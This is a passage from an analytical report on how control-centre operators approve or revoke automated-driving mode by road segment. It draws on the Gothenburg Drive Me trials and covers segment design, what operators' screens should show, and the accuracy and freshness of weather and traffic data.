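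A segment can also open and close too often. The weather service in the Gothenburg project forecast a friction coefficient, a measure of grip, every 15 minutes. Values above 0.7 often indicate good grip and values below 0.6 bad grip. If an operator closed a segment whenever the forecast fell below 0.65, a forecast that wavered between 0.64 and 0.66 could change the segment's status four times an hour. A better rule closes the segment below 0.6 and reopens it only above 0.7, a gap engineers call hysteresis.

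Ríos Insua and colleagues use two limits for a different purpose, which a control centre could adapt. Their system calculates the probability that conditions will be outside the ODD a few steps ahead:

Pr(*G*ₜ₊ₖ ∉ 𝒢 | *D*ₜ)

Here *G*ₜ₊ₖ stands for the conditions *k* steps from now, 𝒢 for the ODD and *D*ₜ for the data so far. The car gives a standard warning when this probability passes a lower limit and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. A control centre could revoke approval at the higher limit and restore it only once the probability fell below the lower one. It would need to look much further ahead, though, because the example's ten half-second steps cover only five seconds.

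Two limits don't help with events that come and go. Firefighters told the Gothenburg researchers that drivers often return to their places after one emergency vehicle has passed, and so block the next. Software that reopens a segment as soon as the first fire engine leaves would cause the same problem. It could check for other vehicles on the same mission, or wait a few minutes before reopening. The delay should apply only to reopening, because a delay in closing would expose cars to the hazard. During the delay, drivers can't use AD mode, even though the road may already be clear.

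### How long should a segment be?

Shorter segments avoid closing too much road but require more decisions. The table shows the same 34 kilometres divided in four ways. The segments in the last row are about as short as those in Volvo's original map would be if its roughly 1,000 pieces covered that distance.

| Segment length | Number of segments | Time to cross at 80 km/h | Segments that a fire engine enters in 10 km |
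|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 km | 5 | 5 minutes | 2 or 3 |
| 2 km | 17 | 90 seconds | About 6 |
| 500 m | 68 | 23 seconds | About 21 |
| 34 m | 1,000 | 1.5 seconds | About 295 |

With segments of 6.8 kilometres, an accident near the far end would end AD mode even for drivers who planned to leave the motorway several kilometres before it. An operator could not decide on each segment if they were only 34 metres long. Even the Gothenburg segments would have meant about 50 closures a day, based on 698 cases of "certain" advice in two weeks, and the tests covered only fire engines from selected stations.

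Very short segments also reduce closures by less than the table suggests. An accident causes a queue, and drivers need distance to take over, so the operator would have to close a good deal of road before the accident anyway. The position of the boundaries may matter as much as the length of the segments. A boundary just before an exit lets a driverless car leave the road, whereas one inside a tunnel could force a driver to take over in a bad place.

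Segment length also affects the privacy of emergency vehicles. Volvo received advice that a fire engine was on a segment but not its exact position, so longer segments revealed less about where it was. Withholding the exact position protects sensitive information about rescue missions, but the project's evaluators recognised that it also makes it harder for Volvo's cloud to work out when a particular car should give way.

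In 2019 the partners tried an alternative without fixed segments. Central traffic control drew a box around a fire engine's predicted path and sent its coordinates to CEVT, the second vehicle developer on the platform. CEVT's system identified its own vehicles inside the box, and only those received the warning. A box can follow the event closely, but it also covers parallel streets and the opposite carriageway. That does little harm when drivers are only told to be careful, but revoking AD mode for every car in the box would be harder to justify.

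### Permission by road section in products and standards

Manufacturers can already buy software that sets permissions by road section. Stone (2023), in *CES 2023*, reported that HERE, a digital-map company, introduced Automated Driving Zones in January 2023. HERE attaches properties to segments of its map, such as a speed or whether the driver may take both hands off the wheel. Each entry can give distances from the start and end of the segment, so a permission can cover only part of it. A company can therefore close part of a long segment without changing how its map is divided.

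A manufacturer can also use the software to give different permissions to different vehicle types, capabilities and software versions, which covers the missing case of a faulty software version. In one of HERE's examples, hands-free driving is allowed only for SUVs on certain limited-access roads in the United States, regardless of traffic.

An operator can select road segments one at a time, by administrative area or by drawing a shape on the map, according to HERE's *How to create an ODD with the ADZ web application*. Each edit starts as a proposal, and the company's settings determine whether it takes effect at once or needs a colleague's approval. This resembles certifying roads more than approving driving live. A second person's review makes sense before a company opens a new motorway to its cars, but may take too long after an accident. HERE allows manufacturers to include live traffic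 and hazard data, so they could use the same map for faster decisions.

ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that BMW used HERE's map to define where drivers could activate its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, and that TomTom, another map company, launched a similar product called RoadCheck. In all these cases the manufacturer decides for its own cars, as Volvo did in Gothenburg.

A road authority needs a different tool, because it has to reach cars of every make. One candidate is the in-vehicle information message, which carries information such as temporary speed limits, lane restrictions and roadworks warnings. The ISO (2024) specification includes a section of the message for automated vehicles and a data structure for rules that apply to them, along with structures for zones, road segments, lanes and vehicle characteristics. An authority should therefore be able to address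 a rule to certain automated vehicles on a certain stretch of road without knowing who made them. ISO is now turning the specification into a full international standard, and its members have the draft for comment.

A manufacturer's map and an authority's message may divide the same road at different points. A car that receives both has to work out where each rule begins and ends, and may drive itself only where both allow it.

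## What does the operator need to know, and how should it be shown?

A car needs only a yes or a no from the control centre. Under the NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026), a map standard from an industry group, a server marks each road or lane ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for a given driving system. The system must stay off if the answer is PROHIBITED; if it is ALLOWED, the car then checks the conditions with its own sensors. An operator who has to choose between them needs far more information than the car does, and may have only a minute or two to take it in.

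### The four things on Volvo's screen

Volvo's team wanted its operator's screen to feel like a flight control tower. According to Drive Sweden, the team wanted to see each car's live position, whether the car was in AD mode, a summary of the route and its segments, and current traffic events. Based only on its own tests, the team considered this information, together with AD advice from central traffic control, enough for an informed decision about one car, one segment or the entire route.

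Each car appeared as a dot on the map. The operator needs the cars' positions to decide about a single car, and to see which cars a closure would affect and which of them will arrive first. But a dot does not show where a car is going. If two cars are equally far from an accident, one may be about to leave at the next exit, so that only the other needs a decision. The dot also lags a little behind the car, and at 80 km/h a car travels about 220 metres in ten seconds.

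The colour of the dot showed whether the car was in AD mode. The operator can therefore see which drivers would have to take over if approval were revoked, and can check afterwards that the dots change colour. The colour does not show why AD mode is off. The driver may prefer to drive or may have taken over to avoid something on the road, or the car may have detected a fault. If three cars drop out of AD mode at the same bend within a minute, there is probably something on the road, and software could alert the operator to the pattern.

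The operator uses the route summary to approve a trip before departure, or to close and reopen segments. However, the summary records decisions and contains little information about the state of the road. A plain "open" looks the same whether an operator checked the segment a minute ago or nobody has looked at it all day.

Traffic events are the usual reason for closing a segment. A report gives the type and location of the event, but the operator may still not know which lanes are blocked, how far back the queue reaches or whether the tow truck has already left.

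AD advice adds a recommendation and its cause. It cannot take account of a particular car, because central traffic control does not know which cars are coming. An operator could also give it too much weight, because much of it rested on traffic events that Volvo's screen already displayed. An operator who saw an accident on the map and then received advice about it was probably seeing the same report twice, and should not have treated the advice as confirmation of the accident.

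### What the list leaves out

Volvo kept the final decision because only it knew what its cars could handle, yet the four items do not include what each car can handle. This omission probably did little harm with a small number of test cars, but it would matter in a mixed fleet. *Information exchange between traffic management centres and automated vehicles* (Kulmala, Kotilainen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Some Level 3 systems work only in slow traffic. In a car with such a system, AD mode becomes available when the car reaches a queue, and the driver has to take over again when the car leaves it. A car that can drive itself at full motorway speed might use AD mode before and after the queue, but need its driver to steer past the accident that caused it.

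A single colour for the segment would therefore be wrong for one of the two cars. The car's body can matter as well as its software. Kulmala (2023), for example, lists flooding that low-profile vehicles may be unable to pass as a road condition. Under the NDS standard, the server can give separate answers for more than 26 types of driving system, and for types that manufacturers define themselves. An operator could not read that many answers for every segment. It would be more practical to sort the company's cars into a few groups by what they can handle, and to display separate statuses only where the groups differ.

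None of the four items concerns the people in the car, although they have to act when the operator revokes AD mode. The driver of a Level 4 car may be asleep, and a driverless taxi may carry a passenger who cannot drive. In interviews and workshops for the Gothenburg project, participants worried that drivers might not react in time or understand the situation when they had to take over.

To deal with this, the operator would only need the car to report that somebody is ready to drive, that somebody is in the driver's seat but has not responded, or that nobody on board can drive. The operator does not need a picture of the driver. For a segment, the operator needs only the totals. If nine of ten approaching drivers are ready and the tenth has not responded, the operator can close the segment in time for the nine to take over and look for a place where the tenth car can stop.

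The operator also needs to know how old and how certain each report is. An accident reported two minutes ago is a reason to act, while one reported 50 minutes ago may be a reason to check whether the road is clear. The central screen displayed the current time of the overall traffic picture, but each event needs its own time. This should be the time when somebody observed the event, because a report that arrives now may describe the road as it was ten minutes ago.

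By 2019 Volvo's cloud gave each reported hazard a "time to live", after which the report expired. It also assigned a hazard greater confidence as more cars reported it. Both are useful, but an expired report should not simply vanish from the screen. It may have expired because cars drove past and found nothing, or because no car has driven past since.

That year's version of central traffic control ranked warnings by "severity". A hazard-light alert from one car ranked lowest, alerts from both makes of car on the same segment ranked higher, and alerts on a stretch with low friction ranked highest. This scale combines how certain a hazard is with how serious it is, which an operator should see separately. When a second car turns on its hazard lights, it becomes more certain that something is wrong, but the hazard is no worse. A possible wrong-way driver calls for a different response from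 a confirmed patch of slush, but a combined score could rank them equally.

The operator needs to see the number of cars a closure would affect, because nobody will count dots on the map while deciding whether to close a segment. Suppose, as before, that 200 of the company's cars pass in AD mode each hour at 80 km/h. There are then 2.5 of them per kilometre, so about five are on a two-kilometre segment at any moment and ten more are on the two segments before it. The operator needs to know both that these 15 drivers may have to take over within minutes and that 200 will lose AD mode over the next hour. If the 15 have a hard shoulder and plenty of warning, closing at once is easy to justify. If the segment is a tunnel, the operator might prefer to let the five cars inside drive out and stop only those behind them from entering in AD mode.

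Trafikverket's list of useful data from the Drive Me pilot also included the number of vehicles on each segment that were in AD mode and the number that were not. The project could only simulate the AD-mode figures, because there were too few cars.

Finally, the operator needs to know what will happen after approval is revoked and, later, what did happen. Before the operator closes a segment, it helps to see where the last exit is and how many cars would have to stop because nobody on board can drive. Afterwards, a changed status in Volvo's cloud confirms only that the segment is closed, not that every driver has taken over. A car without a mobile connection cannot receive the message. The most useful display then would be a short list of cars that have not yet complied.

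Public traffic managers also need some of this information. Kulmala and colleagues consider it important that these managers know when a vehicle is nearing the limits of its ODD, is handing over to its driver or has come to a safe stop.

### The central operator's screen

Carmenta built central traffic control's screen around a map. The screen followed the general principles of command-and-control displays but left out functions unrelated to guiding AD mode. The map had muted colours, and the operator could dim it further so that events and segments stood out. Buttons along the bottom turned layers of information on and off and moved the map to places of special interest.

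One panel listed traffic events in sorted order and another listed certified segments, and the software kept both lists up to date. When the operator selected an entry, the map centred on it and another panel opened with the details. In the 2018 version, a red line marked a segment that Volvo had closed.

A warning, by contrast, appeared as a message on top of the map, so the operator did not have to look for it. It required action. Clicking it took the operator to the affected segment, with all the details of the event, and from there the operator could prepare AD advice.

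This shortcut spares the operator a search when an accident needs attention, but if the map zooms in too closely, the approaching cars and the last exit before the segment may be off the screen. The central operator could not see individual cars anyway, for privacy reasons, but Volvo's operator could. A similar shortcut on Volvo's screen would need to show the road that cars cover in the last several minutes before they reach the accident.

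The central operator could also decide not to act on a warning, and the screen should show that decision too. If one operator dismisses a warning because a breakdown truck is about to leave, the next operator on the shift needs to know that somebody considered the event and when to look at it again.

A live picture of the road would often be the quickest way for the operator to check a warning. Trafikverket offered pictures from traffic and road-condition cameras through the same DATEX II service that supplied its traffic events, but the partners do not mention them among the layers on the central operator's map. A link from the warning to the nearest camera would have let the operator check whether a lane was still blocked. However, cameras do not cover every stretch, and fog can block a camera's view as well as a car's.

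### Keeping an overview with more cars and roads

In 2017 Volvo's team was still looking for a way to keep an overview of more vehicles and segments across a larger area. The partners' later records illustrate the problem.

During the two weeks of fire-engine tests in November 2018, central traffic control logged 31,400 records. They included 4,809 messages with "probable" or "certain" advice, or one every four minutes, day and night. The records came from 251 rescue missions, or one every 80 minutes. Most of the messages were updates about a fire engine that had already been reported. Software handled the advice, so nobody had to read it. If an operator had needed to, a screen that showed each message as a new warning would have been useless, but one entry per mission, updated as the fire engine moved, would have been easy to follow.

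The same applies to road conditions. Kulmala and colleagues analysed what manufacturers, traffic managers and road maintenance contractors need to know about motorways when a traffic jam dissolves, in bad weather and at road works. After checking their priorities in workshops with manufacturers and road authorities and in an online survey of manufacturers, they had 40 high-priority attributes. Recording all 40 for each of the 17 segments in Gothenburg would produce 680 values. Software can compare all of them with each driving system's limits, but an operator should see only those that have crossed a limit or are about to.

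In *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles*, Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023) recommend sorting fault messages by urgency, marking them visually and adding a sound for the most urgent. They drew on publications about control centres, including those for buses, trains and aircraft, and on a workshop with developers of automated vehicles and of control-centre displays. They could not ask people who did the job, because control centres of this kind did not yet exist.

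For segments, urgency should depend on how much time the operator has left to decide. If a car in AD mode is 90 seconds from a minor obstacle, and the nearest one to a serious accident is 20 minutes away, the obstacle needs attention first, but a list sorted by severity would put the accident at the top. The software could instead sort events by the time until the first car in AD mode reaches them, minus the time its driver needs to take over, and use severity to order events with similar deadlines.

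A dot for every car also becomes hard to follow as the number of cars grows. Schwindt and colleagues cite two companies, Ottopia and Einride, that assume one supervisor for every ten vehicles, and ten dots are easy to follow. With several hundred cars, it would be better to display the number in AD mode on each segment and show the individual dots when the operator selects a segment. A total could hide a single car in trouble, so a car that has stopped or failed to respond should stay visible at every zoom level.

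In 2019, Carmenta and its partners aimed instead to automate the whole message flow and use the central screen only for monitoring. This gives the operator fewer tasks, but the operator may still have to understand as much, since somebody who steps in when the software is wrong needs the same facts at shorter notice. At the end of that year, the partners still listed feedback from control-centre operators as future work.

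### What carries over from helping one vehicle

Most research on remote operators concerns a person who helps one vehicle at a time. Shi and colleagues describe monitoring as a prerequisite for both remote assistance and remote driving, and note that almost any data can be monitored, from the vehicle's location to its surroundings. Studies of actual displays are needed to determine which data are worth the screen space.

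Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, collected 57 kinds of information from more than 60 displays in vehicles and remote-operation centres. They asked nine experts, each with at least a year's experience of remote operation, to rate each kind as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). The experts rated each kind separately for each phase, from self-driving through the operator's intervention and back to self-driving. Five experts gave ratings for remote driving and four for remote assistance, which is closer to live approval. The table gives some of the average ratings for remote assistance. Its last column is an inference about what an operator would need in order to approve a segment.

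| Information | Rating while the car drives itself | Rating while the operator helps | Equivalent for a segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 1.75 | 2.00 | Average speed of traffic |
| Who is in control | 1.50 | 2.00 | Number of cars in AD mode |
| Camera video | 1.25 | 2.00 | Road camera near the event |
| Weather | 1.00 | 1.00 | Weather along the whole segment |
| Network quality | 1.00 | 1.50 | Cars that a revocation may not reach |
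| Vehicle model | 0.75 | 0.75 | What each group of cars can handle |
| Occupied seats | 0.25 | 1.00 | Cars with somebody ready to drive |

There were only four raters, so the average moves by 0.5 if one of them changes a rating from irrelevant to necessary. Small differences therefore mean little. It is easier to trust the large ones, such as that the experts wanted video most while helping a vehicle and rated oil level and oil temperature zero in every phase.

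Video from a car's own cameras is much less useful when the decision concerns a road segment. A remote assistant can use a stopped car's cameras to see the object in front of it, but the cameras of a car three minutes from an accident show an ordinary stretch of motorway. The operator needs a view of the accident, from a road camera or from a car that has just passed it.

The vehicle's model, however, matters more to an operator who closes a segment than to a remote assistant. An assistant can manage without it, perhaps because the vehicle works out whether it can carry out the suggested manoeuvre. The operator decides in advance for many cars and has to know which of them could have coped. Information about certainty also matters more to the operator, who often has only somebody else's report and needs to know how far to trust it. An assistant with live video can judge the scene directly,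 and the experts rated a confidence score for the driving system below "nice to have" in every phase of remote assistance.

The ratings also apply only to information that stays on the screen all the time. Wolf and Diermeyer left out brief warnings, such as one for low tyre pressure. Tyre pressure scored just 0.25, yet a car with a flat tyre is not fit for AD mode. A low rating is therefore a reason to hide an item until something is wrong with it. This suits live approval, because most cars and segments are in order most of the time.

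Wolf and Diermeyer then built two versions of a display and tested them with 36 people, with an average age of 26. Each participant guided a car about 50 metres along an American street by clicking on photographs. One version displayed everything throughout, and the other removed some items while the car drove itself. Participants took 64.8 seconds on average with the reduced version, compared with 76.7 with the full one, and rated the reduced version as easier to use. But everyone used the full version first and then repeated the same task with the reduced one, so practice could explain much of the gain. Participants also misclicked slightly more often with the reduced version, 14 times against 10, and a third noticed no difference between the two.

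The experiment therefore provides only weak support for hiding information, although four participants complained that the displays contained too much. It is more useful as a warning about relying on people's own ratings of what they need. The participants rated the map at 1.14 and the experts rated it at 1.75, probably because clicking along 50 metres of road doesn't require a map. For the same reason, ratings from people who help one vehicle may understate what a segment operator needs.

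The fleet manager's information is in some ways a better starting point. Wolf and colleagues worked out the tasks of both roles from earlier publications and regular meetings with specialists in remote operation, driving systems, fleets, mobile communications and vehicle testing. They also studied the work of safety drivers at two sites. In their framework, the remote operator works with video, vehicle data and maps for one car, while the fleet manager follows traffic reports, delays, error messages and battery charge for the whole fleet. An operator who approves segments needs that wide view and details such as how many drivers are ready to take over.

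One part of the remote operator's procedure does carry over directly. After a safe stop, the operator may let the vehicle continue only if it can follow its route by itself and the reason for the stop has gone. Similarly, an operator reopening a segment needs to see why it closed and evidence that the cause has ended. If a car stopped on that segment, the operator also needs to check whether it developed a fault while it waited.

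Wolf and colleagues cite an argument against also giving the segment operator every car's video: one person cannot support a single vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, because each task requires a separate understanding of the situation. If a car stops after a closure, the segment operator should pass it to a colleague and go back to the others.

Schwindt and colleagues propose such a handover from a dispatcher to a second operator, but do not specify what information should go with it. After a closure, the second operator would need at least the car's position and direction of travel, the reason for the closure, why the car stopped and whether anyone on board can drive. Schwindt and colleagues also recommend that software record each message and how staff dealt with it, so that the segment operator would not have to type this while other cars are approaching.

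The table below gives the minimum information the operator needs for each scope of decision, inferred from the Gothenburg design and this research on remote operators. None of the studies tested a screen for approving segments, so a control centre would have to test any such screen with its own operators.

| Scope of the decision | Needed before deciding | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One car | Position and route; faults; what the car can handle; whether somebody is ready to drive | Whether the driver has taken over, or where the car has stopped and why |
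| All cars with one software version | The faults they share; which cars have the version; how many are in AD mode | Cars that have not responded; evidence that a correction works |
| One segment | Place, lanes, age and source of each report; closures already in force; groups of cars that cannot cope; cars in AD mode on the segment and approaching it; last exit | Cars that have taken over, left, stopped or not responded; whether each cause has ended |
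| One driver's trip | Expected arrival time at each segment; closures and forecasts for those times; what the car can handle; whether somebody can drive the closed parts | New closures ahead and the time until the car reaches them |
| A whole road | Extent and likely duration of the hazard; groups of cars that cannot cope; how many drivers would have to take over at once; places where driverless cars can leave or stop | Stopped and unresponsive cars on each segment; segments that are fit to reopen |

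## How accurate and how fresh are the traffic and weather data?

An operator with all this information will still decide wrongly if a report is false, late or missing. In the Gothenburg trials, traffic events led to most decisions about AD mode, but the partners concluded that weather forecasts were not yet accurate enough to guide approval. They published no measurements of how late reports of traffic events arrived or how often the forecasts were wrong, so they relied on judgement both in trusting the traffic reports and in doubting the forecasts.

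### From a forecast to a warning

The partners connected four sources of weather data to central traffic control: Trafikverket's roadside stations, the weather agency SMHI, a Swedish project on winter road maintenance, and Foreca, a commercial forecasting company. Foreca had the most complete service, so the warnings relied mainly on its data. As Drive Sweden describes it, a forecast became a warning in four steps:

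1. Foreca and the partners chose 77 evenly spaced points along the Drive Me route and marked each as ordinary road or bridge.
2. Every 15 minutes Foreca supplied new forecasts for each point, in 15-minute steps for the next two hours and hourly steps for 36 hours.
3. Software at central traffic control matched the points to the nearest certified segments, keeping bridges and ordinary road apart.
4. The software compared the values with thresholds for severe weather and warned the operator when a value crossed one.

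Each forecast gave the air and road surface temperatures, the dew point, the rain and snowfall intensity, the depth of water and snow on the road, and a friction coefficient. It also included a code for the road's condition, from more than 50 categories. Friction determines how far a car travels while braking. At 80 km/h, a car needs about 31 metres to stop on a dry road with a coefficient of 0.8, and about 84 metres if ice or snow reduces it to 0.3. The depth of the water film, in millimetres, helps show where tyres might lose contact with the road.

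The partners also wanted advice about strong winds and poor visibility, but Foreca's road feed had no values for either. Wind was probably easy to add, since Foreca's general forecasts covered the usual weather values. Fog is harder because a fog bank may cover only a short stretch between two points.

With 77 points and 17 segments, each segment had four or five points on average. Whether a segment gets a warning depends on how the software combines its points. If it uses only the point nearest the middle, it can miss an icy bridge at the end of the segment. If one bad point is enough for a warning, the operator may close two kilometres of road because of a 50-metre bridge.

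### Why the partners did not trust the forecasts

Weather stations measure conditions only where they stand, so a forecast for 77 points relies on estimates wherever there is no station. Trafikverket puts its stations where it expects extreme weather, so they do not represent the road in general, and few of them are in cities, where traffic is heaviest. Because of this uncertainty, SMHI forecast road conditions at only three points. Foreca also used radar and satellite data, which may have justified its finer detail, but the partners left checking the forecasts' quality to later trials.

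Volvo worried most about sudden, local showers. Foreca's rain values gave the intensity at single moments 15 minutes apart. A shower five kilometres across that moves at 40 km/h passes over a point in seven and a half minutes, so it can come and go between two forecast times. Volvo wanted to spare the people in its cars an unpleasant ride, though it did not necessarily think that the cars would fail in such a shower. This would mean closing segments more often than safety requires, which makes false alarms more of a nuisance.

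SMHI and Ericsson were already measuring rain in Gothenburg from its effect on the radio links between mobile-phone masts. These measurements could fill some of the gaps between stations, but they do not show whether the road is icy, so the partners also wanted measurements from cars.

The partners concluded that forecasts were not yet "accurate and precise enough" to guide approval, which is reasonable given how few stations there were. To find out how often a forecast would have misled the operator, they would have had to compare each forecast with the conditions that followed and count the correct warnings, misses and false alarms. European road operators already check forecasts this way. CEDR, the association of Europe's national road directors, lists the method in the final version of the study by Kulmala and colleagues, part of the TM4CAD research project.

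Sudden local rain left an empty Waymo taxi stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta in May 2026. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to guide its plans, but the road flooded before the service had issued one, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the company's internal triggers had not taken effect either. In AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo blames the "unpredicted and rapid nature of this storm".

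Waymo also could not count on its cars to handle flooding that the forecasters had missed. Earlier that month, it had recalled nearly 4,000 of them because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A company that cannot predict which streets will flood can suspend service across a whole area, as Waymo did during a November storm, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

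### What cars can add

By 2019 the Gothenburg partners had road measurements from NIRA Dynamics, a Swedish company that estimates friction and roughness from sensors cars already have. NIRA was collecting data from many cars in the area. Central traffic control compared the places where measured friction was below a threshold with hazard-light alerts from Volvo and CEVT vehicles to produce the severity ranking, which put alerts on slippery segments at the top.

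A second hazard-light alert is good evidence of danger only if it is independent of the first. Suppose half of all single alerts on a motorway concern a real danger, and a car of another make is five times as likely to send an alert when there is danger as when there is none. An alert from that car then raises the probability of danger from 50 to 83 per cent. If the second driver turned on the hazard lights only because the first had, the probability stays close to 50 per cent.

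Low friction makes an accident more likely and suggests a cause, but on a frosty morning most road segments may be slippery. If low friction were enough to give a hazard-light alert the highest rank, most alerts would receive it, even those from cars parked safely on the shoulder, and the operator could no longer use the ranking to decide what to look at first.

Measurements from cars also become outdated. If a wet road freezes after the last equipped car has passed, the latest friction value will be too high. Measurements show what the road was like a few minutes ago and forecasts show how it may change, so they are more useful together. SMHI said that car measurements would help it make more detailed forecasts. The partners now had data to check the earlier friction forecasts, although they used them only for warnings.

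The time a warning took to travel from one make of car to the other remains unknown. Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, arranged to record the time at each stage to distinguish delays in the mobile network from delays in the cloud software. They were still collecting data when the project ended. Volvo reported "approved latency and accuracy" but gave no figures. The partners reported that the positions of emergency vehicles arrived only every 20 to 30 seconds.

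### Three safe stops in three minutes

A car in AD mode can also reveal a hazard by stopping for it. But Volvo's privacy rule would hold back the alert until, for example, three cars had stopped within three kilometres and three minutes. Whether this rule works depends mainly on how many cars are in AD mode.

Suppose a hazard makes 30 per cent of these cars stop, all within three kilometres, and that the cars arrive independently of each other. The number of stops, *N*, then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a given time when their average rate is known. If *m* is the average number of stops in three minutes, the chance of an alert is:

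Pr(*N* ≥ 3) = 1 − exp(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2)

The terms in the second bracket account for no stops, one stop and two stops. With 200 cars an hour, ten arrive in three minutes on average and three of them stop, so *m* is 3 and the chance of an alert is 58 per cent. With 20 cars an hour, *m* is 0.3 and the chance is 0.4 per cent.

The last two columns of the table show what happens if the hazard stays in place and the software continuously checks the previous three minutes.

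| Cars in AD mode per hour | Chance of an alert in one three-minute window | Average number of stops before an alert | Average wait for an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 33 | 5.5 hours |
| 100 | 19% | 4.7 | 9 minutes |
| 200 | 58% | 3.3 | 3 minutes |
| 400 | 94% | 3.0 | 1.5 minutes |

With 20 cars an hour, somebody would report the hazard by telephone long before the rule triggered an alert. In practice, stops may cluster, because a stationary car can make the next one stop. The alert would then come sooner, but only after the first stopped car had become a hazard itself.

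Two safe stops within three minutes are enough for the software to rule out coincidence. Suppose one car in a thousand makes a safe stop on the same three kilometres because of a fault in the car itself. With 200 cars an hour, the chance of two such stops in a three-minute window is about one in 20,000. Requiring a third stop therefore mainly protects privacy, but it delays the alert.

A small fleet could use a longer window. With 20 cars an hour, three stops within 30 minutes are as likely as three stops within three minutes with 200 cars an hour, but the alert may come almost half an hour after the first stop. Requiring only one stop would help more, but so few cars pass that the chance of an alert in the first three minutes would still be only 26 per cent.

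The rule also loses much of the benefit of a shared centre. If four manufacturers each have 50 cars an hour on the road and each counts only its own stops, the chance that at least one of them sends an alert in the first three minutes is about 15 per cent. If the centre counted all the stops together, the chance of an alert would be 58 per cent. But the centre would then have to receive reports of single stops, which the rule is meant to prevent.

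### Late and missing reports

Accident reports often depend on someone seeing the accident and calling the police or a traffic centre. For many kinds of information, CEDR puts the time between an event and its acceptance by a traffic management centre at about ten minutes. If 200 cars an hour pass the site in AD mode, about 33 will reach it in that time without a warning from the centre.

The reported location can also be vague. Road operators have usually given only the stretch between two junctions, which is accurate to between 500 metres and ten kilometres. An operator who knows only that an accident happened somewhere on a ten-kilometre stretch might have to close five two-kilometre segments to be sure of closing the right one.

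The TM4CAD researchers recommended quality levels for about 2035, when they expected enough connected and automated vehicles to be on the road to supply much of the data. They set separate levels for each of the three situations they had studied.

| Recommended level | End of a traffic jam | Bad weather | Road works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until a centre accepts the event | Under 2 minutes | Under 5 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
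| Events reported correctly | 94% | 90% | 98% |
| Events missed | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Accuracy of location | 10 m | 100 m | 10 m |
| Time that the service is available | 99% | 99% | 99% |

In the first two columns, correct reports and missed events add up to less than 100 per cent. The rest are presumably events that a centre publishes with the wrong type, time or place. These errors can be as harmful as missed events, since the operator may close one segment while cars drive into the hazard on another.

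Even these levels would leave many cars without a warning. Centres would have to meet the time limits in only 95 per cent of cases, and a report may take up to another minute to appear on the national access point, a country's shared portal for traffic data. A car travelling at 80 km/h that is four kilometres away when unannounced road works begin would reach them just as the report appeared. Closer cars would arrive before the report and must rely on their own sensors.

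The recommendations also show why a forecast's age is a poor measure of its quality. Regular weather updates may be up to 20 minutes apart, and Foreca's 15-minute updates already met that standard in 2017. The harder requirement is to report a critical change within five minutes, which means sending it between regular updates. The researchers considered one weather station every 50 kilometres enough outside known trouble spots, such as bridges that freeze early and valleys that collect fog, but a local shower could easily fall between two stations.

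### No event or no data?

An empty event list can mean that the road is clear, that there is a hazard nobody has seen yet, or that the data feed has failed. The operator may reasonably keep a segment open in the first case, but needs to know about the other two.

The easiest fault to detect is a feed that has stopped. The sender can transmit a short message at fixed intervals, even when it has nothing to report, and the receiving software can raise an alarm if the message does not arrive. This check does not detect faults earlier in the chain, such as a roadside sensor that keeps sending the same temperature. Road operators look for those by comparing a sensor's values with each other and with those of neighbouring sensors.

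The recommended availability of 99 per cent would allow about 88 hours of failure a year, not counting short planned breaks in quiet periods. If a company closed every segment whenever the feed failed, its drivers would lose AD mode for all that time, but if it left every segment open, cars would be driving themselves without outside warnings. It makes sense to distinguish between segments, because a failed weather feed matters less on a quiet road in dry daylight than on a bridge on a winter night.

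The operator needs to know how many cars have passed recently, because a road with no reported hazards may be clear or may not have been checked. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a hazard that would stop 30 per cent of cars in AD mode. If no car has passed, the chance remains 1 per cent. If ten cars have passed and none has stopped, it falls to about 0.03 per cent. Ten cars take three minutes to pass when traffic is 200 cars an hour, and half an hour when it is 20.

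The privacy rule makes the absence of an alert weaker evidence that there is no hazard. If central traffic control learns of stops only in groups of three, one or two of ten passing cars can stop without triggering an alert. After ten cars and no alert, the chance of a hazard is about 0.4 per cent, more than ten times as high as when the centre learns of every stop. Volvo's operator could see individual cars, and so had better reason than the operator at central traffic control to take the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no hazard.

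Software at central traffic control could have used the traffic figures in Volvo's messages to mark each segment as recently driven and clear, not recently driven, or without data. For a segment not recently driven, the operator might only need to check a road camera.

It must also be clear in advance which roads the data cover. According to CEDR's report, road operators should list every gap in the network they claim to cover. Without such a list, a road with no sensors and no reporting cars looks safe because the map shows no hazards there.

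### What road authorities can provide

The TM4CAD researchers worked out how a car could learn about conditions it cannot measure itself, an idea they call distributed ODD attribute value awareness. In their example, a car approaching fog cannot judge how dense it is, but a roadside weather station can measure the visibility and send it to the car. The NDS Association describes a similar arrangement for its map standard. Software outside the car uses data on closures and weather, along with data from the fleet, to find places where conditions will exceed the ODD, and the cars send back what their sensors detect.

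Companies that develop driving systems are not sure they can rely on such data. Eight answered the researchers' survey, and at least half agreed with each proposed priority, but one rated more than 90 per cent of the items as low priority. Some commented that road operators could not guarantee the quality of the information, and that the developer would still be responsible if the information contributed to a crash. Kulmala and colleagues note that information from within the range of a car's sensors can serve as a backup, while information from further away could extend the area in which the car may drive itself. A control centre mainly supplies information from further away, which the car cannot check.

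The authorities also need data from the companies. According to CEDR's report, a location accuracy of 100 metres or better is achievable across the network only if connected vehicles supply the data, except in cases such as road works, where contractors can install equipment. Companies want good data before they rely on them, but the data will become good only when companies share what their cars observe. Volvo's hesitation over sharing measurements in Gothenburg suggests that this may take a long time.

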